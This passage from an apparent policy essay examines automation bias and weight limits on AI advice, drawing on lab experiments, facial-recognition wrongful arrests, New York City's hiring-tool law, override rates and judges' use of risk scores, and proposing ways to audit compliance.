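Giving advice less weight does not by itself make estimates more accurate. Suppose an officer initially estimates a 40% risk for each of two applicants and the software estimates 80% for both, but the true risk is 80% for the first applicant and 40% for the second. With a weight of 0.75 on the software's advice, the officer ends at 70% for both, which is 10 points too low for the first and 30 too high for the second. With a weight of 0.25, the officer ends at 50% for both, which is 30 points too low for the first and 10 too high for the second. The total error is 40 points in both cases. The officer can reduce it only by trusting the software more for the first applicant than for the second, which requires some way of telling when the software is wrong.

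### Explanations and extra detail

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that explanations mostly made people follow AI advice more, though they might seem likely to help people spot errors. The researchers asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75% of the cars.

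One group saw only the model's overall verdict. A second also saw its verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone. A third saw the overall verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts with explanations.

The group that saw only the overall verdict followed it 68% of the time when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. In the group that saw everything, these figures were 77% and 65%. The extra information thus led people to follow both right and wrong verdicts more often, by nearly the same amount.

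Overall accuracy still rose from 62% to 67%, because the advice was usually right. If the model had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in how often people followed the advice would have reduced accuracy. This matters for police searches, where a program may produce a top candidate even if the person on camera is not in the database.

Telling these participants simply to trust the model less would probably have made their decisions worse. They overrode its advice in about 30% of decisions, and roughly two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. All four groups would have done better by following the model every time. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI also did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

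Participants followed the model's advice more when they saw that its separate photograph and specification verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Seeing the verdicts disagree hardly changed participants' decisions. Treating agreement as extra evidence here is similar to mistaking a second face recognition program for independent corroboration.

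Participants saw the advice together with the car, so the experiment cannot show what any individual would have decided without it. The groups can still be compared because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them. But participants received a fixed payment and faced no consequences for a bad decision, so a detective might take more care than they did, or might be more rushed.

### The threshold for enough evidence

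Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory to separate two changes that are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is how well someone tells true cases from false ones. The criterion is how much evidence they want before they say yes. If H is the share of true cases that a person accepts, F is the share of false cases that they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, then:

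sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The researchers gave 290 people sets of 16 words, including misleading words that suggested a false theme, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants worked alone, and others received recommendations that were prepared with GPT-4 and were 70% accurate. Another group received no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainty with AI help.

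Recommendations did not significantly change sensitivity or overall accuracy, but they lowered the criterion by 0.19, or by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people who worked alone.

A shift of 0.34 can matter a good deal. Suppose an analyst accepts 69% of true face matches and 31% of false ones. If the criterion falls by 0.34 and sensitivity stays the same, the analyst accepts about 80% of the true matches and 44% of the false ones. The starting figures are invented, and word puzzles are very different from police work, but the calculation shows how a recommendation could put more innocent people at risk without making anyone worse at comparing faces.

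Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no stricter. Training detectives to compare faces might therefore help them catch bad matches without correcting a general readiness to accept matches. Correcting that readiness might require a stricter standard of evidence, or a tool that helps them compare faces without naming a suspect. Such a tool may slow detectives down, since participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation were the slowest group, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

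### Warnings, uncertainty and first judgements

A general warning that software can be wrong is the easiest safeguard to add, but some experiments give it to every participant and so cannot measure its effect. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), researchers told all 35 clinicians that a simulated decision-support system could occasionally make mistakes, but withheld its error rate to avoid biasing them. The experiment still provides a useful comparison between information alone and information with recommendations.

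Information about uncertainty in a particular case looks more promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such information made people deliberate more, helped them notice unreliable advice and reduced overreliance. It can only do this if the software is less confident when it is wrong, but a face recognition program may give an innocent look-alike a very high score.

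Measures that reduce overreliance can also make people discount good advice. Mishra and colleagues describe a study in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on it less, whether or not the AI was right. They contrast this with a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. A weight limit should also reduce reliance specifically on wrong advice, but a fixed cap treats right and wrong advice alike.

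Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept the advice, for example by requiring a first judgement or delaying the output. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces overreliance but takes more effort. A first judgement also preserves the person's own view for comparison with the advice. Comparing the two doesn't show which is right, so the person may still drop a correct answer when the software disagrees.

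A ban on relying solely on AI output often requires people to postpone a decision. For example, a detective who has only a face match has to leave the case open. The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggest that AI advice makes it harder to hold off on deciding, even when the advice is wrong.

Tying participants' pay to accuracy helped somewhat. They withheld judgement more often, both with and without AI advice. In a study of 853 participants who could not choose whether to receive the advice, financial stakes improved accuracy only for those who received it. Experiments without stakes may therefore exaggerate how readily people accept bad advice. Police and officials also have something at stake, but they aren't always rewarded for caution, since leaving a case open can count against a detective.

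### Doctors and wrong advice

Experiments with doctors show that experts can also trust software too much. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Wrong AI suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 80% to 20%. Experience helped considerably, but the share still fell from 82% to 46% for very experienced radiologists. The AI system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists make such errors in practice.

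*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training had a large protective effect among radiology residents, but it tested only 20, and they read written descriptions instead of images. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a more capable language model still misled physicians.

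These results do not mean that doctors should ignore AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made those decisions significantly worse than they were without advice. Discounting all advice equally would reduce both the benefit and the harm. Whether patients would benefit depends on how often the advice is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

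A randomised trial in working clinics found less sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in areas such as diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans.

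The researchers took this as compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. It is good evidence that the chatbot did not change their notes in a consistent way. But if its assessments usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look much the same whether the doctors had checked its work or copied it. To tell which they did, the researchers would have to look at the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

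## What happened where limits were in force

The evidence from practice is patchier than the evidence from experiments. It consists of lawsuits, police records that journalists obtained, a hiring law in New York City, and some statistical studies of officials who use scores. Experimenters know when the advice is wrong because they plant the mistakes themselves, but detectives and hiring managers have no such way to tell, and neither does anyone who later checks whether they kept to a limit on how much weight to give it.

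### A line-up in St. Louis

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. The city's facial recognition policy warned officers that results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". According to the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), a transit police detective ran a facial recognition search on a still from a blurry video. A hood and a surgical mask hid much of the attacker's face. The software returned several possible matches, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent ties to the scene.

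Police showed Feldman six photographs, one of them Gatlin's. Feldman had a brain injury from the beating and said he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph aside and pointed to another man, but the detectives did not immediately accept his choice. When he became unsure, one detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap, and he picked Gatlin.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge ruled in February 2024 that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the charges the next month.

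The detectives may not have broken the wording of the city's rule, because the match was not literally their sole basis. They also had an eyewitness. But Gatlin was in the line-up because the software had matched him, and a witness who picks out a look-alike adds little to that match. Questioned in court by Gatlin's lawyer, the lead detective said he did not consider this a reliable way to identify a suspect.

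### What the Washington Post counted

The Post's reporters identified 75 American police departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases contradicting the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

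The figure of 15 out of 23 is the share of departments with at least one arrest that broke the rules, not the share of arrests that did. A department that broke the rules once in 200 cases counts the same as one that broke them every week. The departments that shared detailed records may also differ from the rest, and it is hard to guess in which direction.

The Post's standard was also stricter than many of the rules. The newspaper counted arrests in which officers had only compared the photographs themselves or shown the suspect's picture to a witness. Some of those arrests would probably have satisfied a rule like Washington State's, which requires only some other evidence.

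Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor said officers must be allowed "to use common sense and available methods". One of the four people pleaded guilty to theft, so officers can break a limit on the weight given to AI output and still arrest the right person. The other cases were still pending.

The Post also found eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face match. According to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), police had not checked alibis in six of these cases and had not collected key evidence in five. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. A sole-basis rule does not make officers look for evidence against a match.

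In one of the eight cases, Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after facial recognition correctly identified him in a bank's surveillance video. He had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the same day, and the bank's investigator had sent the police the wrong clip. More accurate software would not have prevented this mistake, which the police would have caught by checking his account or the time on the transaction.

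### Fourteen wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people whom American police wrongfully arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 after relying on false face matches. In at least seven of the cases, the match tainted a witness's identification, typically because police went straight from the search result to a photo line-up.

In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the two photographs. This is even weaker corroboration than a line-up, because the officer knows which person the software chose and never saw the crime. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

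Kimberlee Williams, the most recent addition to the list, lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals there. A bank investigator had sent an image of the thief to an email list of police and private investigators, and a recipient ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her, but wrote to police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

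Her arrest in 2021 came before Maryland's statute on face matches, but the statute might not have prevented this problem. A detective who reads that somebody "recognized" a suspect may not realise that a program made the match. The first county's investigation also looks like a second reason for suspicion, although both came from the same search. According to Yu and Wessler, the police did not tell the court about the facial recognition when they applied for a warrant, so the judge could not have limited its weight either.

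### Florida and England

The agency that runs a search is often not the one that makes the arrest. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, provides facial recognition to hundreds of police departments. Police in Jacksonville Beach arrested a man after the system suggested him as the most similar candidate. He is suing both agencies with the ACLU's support, in a case that became public in 2026.

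Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the sheriff's office replied that its results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently. The office said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause and that only the person who made that finding was liable. The two agencies had agreed that officers would be trained before using the system.

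The sheriff's reading of the rule is right, and it makes sense to hold the arresting officer responsible. But training officers before their first search is no check on what they do afterward. If the agency that owns the software will not look at the arrests, and the agency making them did not think it was breaking a rule, nobody will notice a violation until somebody sues.

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had been at work at the time and had never visited the town. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that he spent ten hours in a cell before officers showed him a picture of the suspect. When he asked whether it looked like him, they laughed at the lack of resemblance.

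Thames Valley Police later told Choudhury that bias in the technology may have contributed to his arrest, but denied racial profiling because officers had first assessed the images themselves. Britain has no specific law on police facial recognition, so the arrest did not breach a statutory limit on the weight given to AI output. The case is a useful test of the alternative, which is to rely on a human check. Police forces had lobbied to keep search settings that produce more candidates and more biased results, also arguing that human operators would make the final decision on any arrest.

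South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd in a list of suggested matches. Their choice of someone so far down the list suggests that they used some judgement rather than accepting the top result, and human judgement can add its own mistakes.

### Detroit's tighter rule

Detroit's first facial recognition policy, from 2019, barred arrests based solely on a match. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking she had not committed. In 2024 the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit and agreed to a more precise rule, under which officers may not request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law, according to Yu and Wessler.

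The new rule specifies the kind of corroboration that had failed most often. To apply it, a detective or supervisor only has to set aside the match and the line-up and see what evidence remains, without estimating how much the match contributed. The rule still allows weak evidence like the dark jacket, unless somebody insists that the remaining evidence connect the person to the crime.

Detroit's use of the software fell sharply at about the same time. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced an investigative lead. A member of the city's police board called the low use "a good thing" and said she wanted to keep the technology for "the last resort".

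The settlement probably contributed to the decline, though the numbers were already falling before it, and three lawsuits over mistaken arrests would make any department cautious. The decline does not show that officers now obey the limit, because with one lead in a year they had hardly any occasion to break it. A year without a wrongful arrest would not prove much either. If one search in a hundred led to a wrongful arrest, nine searches would still have about a 91% chance of producing none.

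If officers skip searches to avoid the extra work, they lose good leads along with bad ones, and the figures do not measure this loss. It is unclear whether Detroit lost many good leads, because nobody has reported how many of the earlier searches helped solve a crime.

### The missing denominator

These cases don't show how often police follow a sole-basis rule. When a detective gets a match, checks the man's alibi and drops the case, newspapers have nothing to report. Fourteen wrongful arrests would also be a much worse record out of a few hundred arrests than out of a hundred thousand.

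Police rarely publish figures on their use of facial recognition. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations from departments in 15 states, and found that many of the people arrested never learned that police had used the software. When the Post published a later investigation, only seven states required disclosure. In the complaint against Gatlin, police wrote only that he "has been identified".

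The count of wrongful arrests is also too low by an unknown amount, because it leaves out innocent people who pleaded guilty or never learned what had led police to them. And it measures harm rather than how often police broke the limits. The Florence officers lacked independent evidence against someone who later pleaded guilty, while the St. Louis detectives could say they had a witness. Counting breaches would require a sample of all arrests that followed a match, including the correct ones.

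### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to regulate software according to the weight employers give it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

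The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then defined "substantially assist or replace" in its final rules of 2023. A tool meets the definition if an employer relies solely on its score or other simplified output, uses that output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, or uses it as one of a set of criteria in which it is "weighted more than any other criterion". All three uses are legal, but they trigger the duties to audit and notify.

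This is a rare attempt to define weight in a way that can be calculated, but it is easy to find cases where it goes wrong. Suppose an employer gives 40% of the marks to an interview and 30% to each of two software scores. Neither score outweighs the interview, so neither tool is covered, although software supplies 60% of the marks. If the employer merged the two scores into one, the law would apply. The law also does not cover an employer who gives equal weight to a software score, an interview and a written test.

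A criterion's official weight may also differ from its actual influence on the final marks. Suppose the interview counts for 70% and the software for 30%, but interviewers give nearly everybody a similar mark. If interview marks have a standard deviation of 4 points and software scores have one of 20, the interview contributes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points of spread to the final marks and the software contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6. If the two are uncorrelated, the software accounts for about 82% of the variance in the final marks and largely decides who comes first.

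Commenters foresaw some of these difficulties. CDT (2022), a digital rights group in Washington, objected that the proposed definition was narrower than the law it was meant to interpret. That draft would also have covered outputs that "modify" conclusions from other factors, but the final rules cover only outputs that overrule them. Another commenter, in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, asked about a candidate score based 90% on structured panel interviews. Such a score is a machine output made mostly from human judgements, so comparing its weight with that of "other" criteria makes little sense.

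### How few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search employers' websites for the required documents as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

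Wright and colleagues declined to call the figure mass disobedience, because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They call this "null compliance". An employer might not use a covered tool, might use one but give its output less weight than something else, or might send its notices by email. Two employers can use identical software and only one be covered, because coverage depends on what their managers do with the output.

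Employers used this freedom. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not really covered. Others announced that they did not rely solely on software, apparently thinking this exempted them, though the rules also cover two other kinds of use.

Employers also had a good reason to stay out of the law's scope. The city sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, but a published audit with bad figures could help somebody bring a discrimination case under federal law. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination. But some auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, so the published audits probably overrepresent favorable results.

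A larger search a year later had broadly similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, though more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and the researchers noticed new reports replacing old ones at the same web address.

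### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test complaints to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

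The gap between one problem and 17 mostly reflects the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, and where companies had posted the results, and has little to do with how much weight employers gave the scores. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. All of them had accepted, at least by their conduct, that the law might cover them. An employer that had decided its score counted for slightly less than the interview was not on the list, and no one checked whether it had weighed the two correctly.

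Complaints were unlikely to expose non-compliance, because a rejected applicant cannot see the weights and may not know that software was involved. One of the Comptroller's test callers was told to complain to the employer. The department cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. It also declined the Comptroller's recommendation to investigate why there were so few complaints.

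Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to start investigations on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. It promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would at least let an inspector ask how managers use a score. It would not commit to a process for finding possible violations without a complaint.

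Enforcement may become tougher. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported that the department had more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises employers to make an inventory of their hiring tools. An inventory doesn't show what managers did with the tools, so an inspector checking how much weight a score carried will also need individual candidates' marks.

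### How often officials override a score

Some governments record what officials did with an AI output. The override rate, the share of cases in which the human decides against the AI's recommendation, is easy to calculate when a computer system stores both the recommendation and the final decision.

Poland introduced profiling for unemployed people in 2014. A program used their answers to a questionnaire to place each person in one of three groups, which determined the help they could get. Counsellors could change the result. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Counsellors had little time for each person, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. Poland abolished the system in 2019 after its Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against it, but the low rate of changes is still a warning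 about rules like Austria's for its job-seeker score, where a court relied heavily on counsellors' power to make corrections.

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. Officers accepted its score about 95% of the time, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation. The Times also described a judicial review of 98 killings in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Spain introduced a revised version in 2025, so the 95% figure applies to the older one.

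The two rates are less comparable than they look. Spanish officers could raise a risk level but not lower it, so the 5% override rate leaves out disagreement with scores they thought were too high, and there might have been a good deal of it. The rate also doesn't show which scores the officers changed. If they raised exactly the 5% that were dangerously low, the human check was working well.

A low override rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are obedient or lazy. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override it in 5% of cases, but so might a reviewer who changes one case in twenty at random. Poland's figure is stronger evidence because two experienced counsellors sorting the same people into three groups would almost certainly disagree more often than once in 170 cases. To measure how much the score influenced the officials, a researcher has to know what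 they would have decided without it.

### Judges before and after

One way to measure a tool's effect is to compare decisions before and after it is introduced. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments when setting bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the change altered bail practice considerably but led to only slightly more defendants being released, and that judges drifted back to their old habits over time. Because the requirement was part of a wider criminal justice reform, it is difficult to separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the other changes.

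In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. After judges began using a risk assessment tool, defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and defendants with lower scores received shorter ones. But judges continued to show leniency to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age, and they appeared to use the scores less over time.

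People may disregard AI output as well as rely on it too much. Counsellors in Poland hardly ever changed a profile, while judges in Kentucky and Virginia felt free to ignore scores they disagreed with. Judges have more independence, more time per case, and their own ideas about what a fair sentence is. A weight limit designed for Polish counsellors might therefore have no effect in a courtroom.

### Jumps at a threshold

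A cleaner method, which economists call regression discontinuity, is possible because many tools turn a continuous score into a few labels. COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Two defendants on either side of the line between low and medium may have almost the same record, but the judge sees different labels. If judges ignored the labels, the rate of detention would rise smoothly with the underlying score. A jump at the line means that the label itself changed decisions.

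Cowgill (2018) applied the method to COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*. Defendants just above a threshold spent one to four weeks longer in jail before trial than those just below it, and the effect was particularly strong for Black defendants. The judges had discretion and presumably looked at much else in the file, yet small score differences that indicated almost nothing about the defendants still affected how long they were held.

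Such a jump can serve as a removal test for a group of people. Suppose judges detain 40% of defendants just below the line and 46% just above it. If the label never makes a judge more lenient, it was decisive for six in every hundred defendants just above the line, though nobody can tell which six. Judges would have detained the other 40 anyway, but each of them could wrongly blame the label.

The method measures only the effect of moving from one label to the next, so it misses whatever weight judges give to the score in general. It also doesn't measure the effect on most defendants, whose scores are far from a threshold. If a tool gives judges a plain number and no labels, there is no jump to measure, however closely judges follow the number. The comparison also fails if clerks can change a borderline score enough to cross a threshold, because the defendants on the two sides would then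 no longer be alike.

### Withholding the score at random

The most convincing way to measure how much weight officials give a score is to hide the score from them in randomly chosen cases. Apart from chance, the two groups of cases then differ only in whether the official saw the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers did this with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that predicts whether an arrested person will miss court or commit another crime. Staff calculated the assessment for everyone, but the judge received it in only about half of the cases.

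Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Giving the judge the assessment made little overall difference to decisions. There were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, effects that would partly cancel out in the average. In a later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions.

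In Dane County the assessment seldom decided the outcome, and the judge did not need a rule to keep it that way. That is somewhat reassuring for a weight limit, but it would be rash to expect the same from a detective with a face match, who often has no other suspect, or even from another judge.

A trial of this sort also helps researchers interpret the override rate. Staff calculate the hidden scores too, so researchers can measure how often an official agrees with scores he or she hasn't seen. Suppose an official agrees with 70% of hidden scores and 90% of visible ones. The override rate is 10%, but it is more informative that showing the score raised agreement by 20 percentage points. If the official agreed with 89% of hidden scores instead, the override rate would still be 10%, but showing the score would raise agreement by only one point, so the official would hardly be using the tool.

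Randomly withholding a score is not always acceptable. Few people would want to hide a danger warning from the police in half of domestic violence cases. But this objection is weaker when officials have no proof that the warning helps, because they do not know whether people are better off with it or without it.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

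The staff doubted scores selectively, which participants in most of the laboratory experiments did not do. The staff had a caller's account and the family's records, so they had some way to tell when a score did not fit.

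## How compliance with a weight limit could be audited

The researchers in Dane County could measure how much a risk score influenced the judge because they controlled when the judge saw it. An auditor usually arrives after the decision and has only the records the agency kept. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that "externally proving a decision was actually made by a human is almost impossible". A weight limit seems even harder to check, because the auditor also has to find out how much the person relied on the AI output.

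It may be hard to prove that a person was biased toward AI output. A court case usually concerns one failure, but psychologists need many decisions to establish a bias. Re-enacting the original working conditions as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive. Calling a decision biased also requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and people often disagree about that. For example, a vendor might set a fairness threshold for its hiring software that requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. An employer that invites four of ten men and three of ten women is below the threshold, at 75%, but may still think the process was fair.

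Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias. A psychologist could examine what an agency told its staff about the bias or look for signs of inattention in time stamps.

A legislature can write a weight limit that depends on the evidence in the file instead of on what the official was thinking, which probably nobody can reconstruct. An auditor with hundreds of decisions can also run tests that are impossible with one.

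### What outsiders found out about Uber

Outsiders have sometimes shown that no person really made a decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court considered Uber's human reviews only a symbolic act. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers. The court accepted that a person had intervened in the fourth driver's case, because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation.

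In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that the regulator had fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed.

The Amsterdam judges expected Uber to describe what its reviewers did, and Uber could not, so the judges did not have to prove what a reviewer had thought. This approach works well when there was hardly any review, but less well in a case like the fourth driver's, where there was an interview. A record of an interview proves that someone spoke to the driver, but it doesn't prove that anything the driver said could have outweighed the software's output.

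### The record of one decision

To check a weight limit in a single case, an auditor needs a record with five parts:

- The output, the software version and settings, and the stated error rate for similar inputs. For a face search, this includes the other candidates and their scores.
- What the official saw, in what order and when.
- A judgement that the official entered before the software showed its output.
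- The other evidence and the origin of each item, including whether the output led to it.
- The official's reasons, written before acting on the decision and linked to particular items of evidence.

ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit toolkit, already tells organisations to log when and why a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and what the reviewer considered before deciding. The record of what the reviewer considered is more useful for auditing a weight limit, because an override log omits every case in which the reviewer agreed with the AI.

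Agencies are most likely to omit the origin of the evidence from their records. A detective can note in a few seconds that he looked up an address because of a face match. If he doesn't, six months later he may honestly remember the address as a separate reason for suspicion.

### A reviewer who does not see the output

With such a record, an agency can have a clerk remove the software's output from the file, along with any evidence that a false output could easily have produced. A second person who does not know what the software found then decides whether the remaining evidence and reasons are enough to support the decision.

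The detective's file from the shop theft shows how this could work. The times and entries are invented.

| Time | Entry | Origin | Does the reviewer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:05 | The shop assistant describes a man of about 30 in a dark jacket | Interview before the search | Yes |
| Monday, 11:20 | The detective's first judgement: no suspect | Entered before the search | Yes |
| Monday, 11:32 | A match to a booking photograph | Facial recognition | No |
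| Monday, 11:50 | The man lives four miles from the shop | Police records, because of the match | Yes |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The man owns a dark jacket | His social media page, because of the match | Yes |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | The assistant picks him out of a line-up | Line-up built around the match | No |
| Thursday, 9:00 | The detective requests an arrest warrant | The detective's reasons | Yes, without the match and line-up |

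The reviewer is left with an address and a common jacket as evidence. The reviewer should reject the request under a ban on decisive reliance, but might have to accept it under a literal ban on sole reliance, so the agency has to tell its reviewers exactly what question to answer. "Does anything here connect this man with the theft?" is much more useful than "Is there any other evidence?"

Suppose the detective had also obtained records placing the man's phone in the shop at the time of the theft, with a likelihood ratio of 100 after allowing for his living nearby. Using the earlier figures for the starting odds, the address and the jacket, the odds without the match and the line-up are 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, so the reviewer would probably approve an arrest. The clerk can leave the records in even though the match led to them because, like the stolen goods in the earlier example, they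 would be unlikely to fit an innocent look-alike.

The detective may still have made up his mind as soon as he saw the match, and the reviewer cannot tell whether he did. This matters little for accuracy, because the phone records would justify the arrest even if the match were false. The Strasbourg judges similarly work from written reasons and the remaining evidence.

Hiding the output from a reviewer is difficult. A reviewer who sees both the security camera still and the booking photograph will compare the faces and may make the same mistake as the software, so the clerk should remove at least one of the pictures. The reviewer may also guess that a match is missing, because the file contains no other reason to suspect this man. Mixing in files about people the police investigated and cleared would at least stop reviewers from assuming that every suspect has a hidden match against him.

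The clerk can make mistakes too. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers each compared 400 pairs of cases, before and after a change to one item of evidence. They answered without seeing the expected result, the AI models' judgements or one another's answers. They found that 389 of the changes did what the researchers intended. If editing short cases under a written rule goes wrong about 3% of the time, removing every trace of a match from a police file will probably go wrong more often.

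### What a high agreement rate means

An auditor with many decisions to review might start by counting how often officials agree with the software, but this count can make officials seem to follow software they never look at. Suppose the software and an unaided official are each right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%, so they agree in 90.5%.

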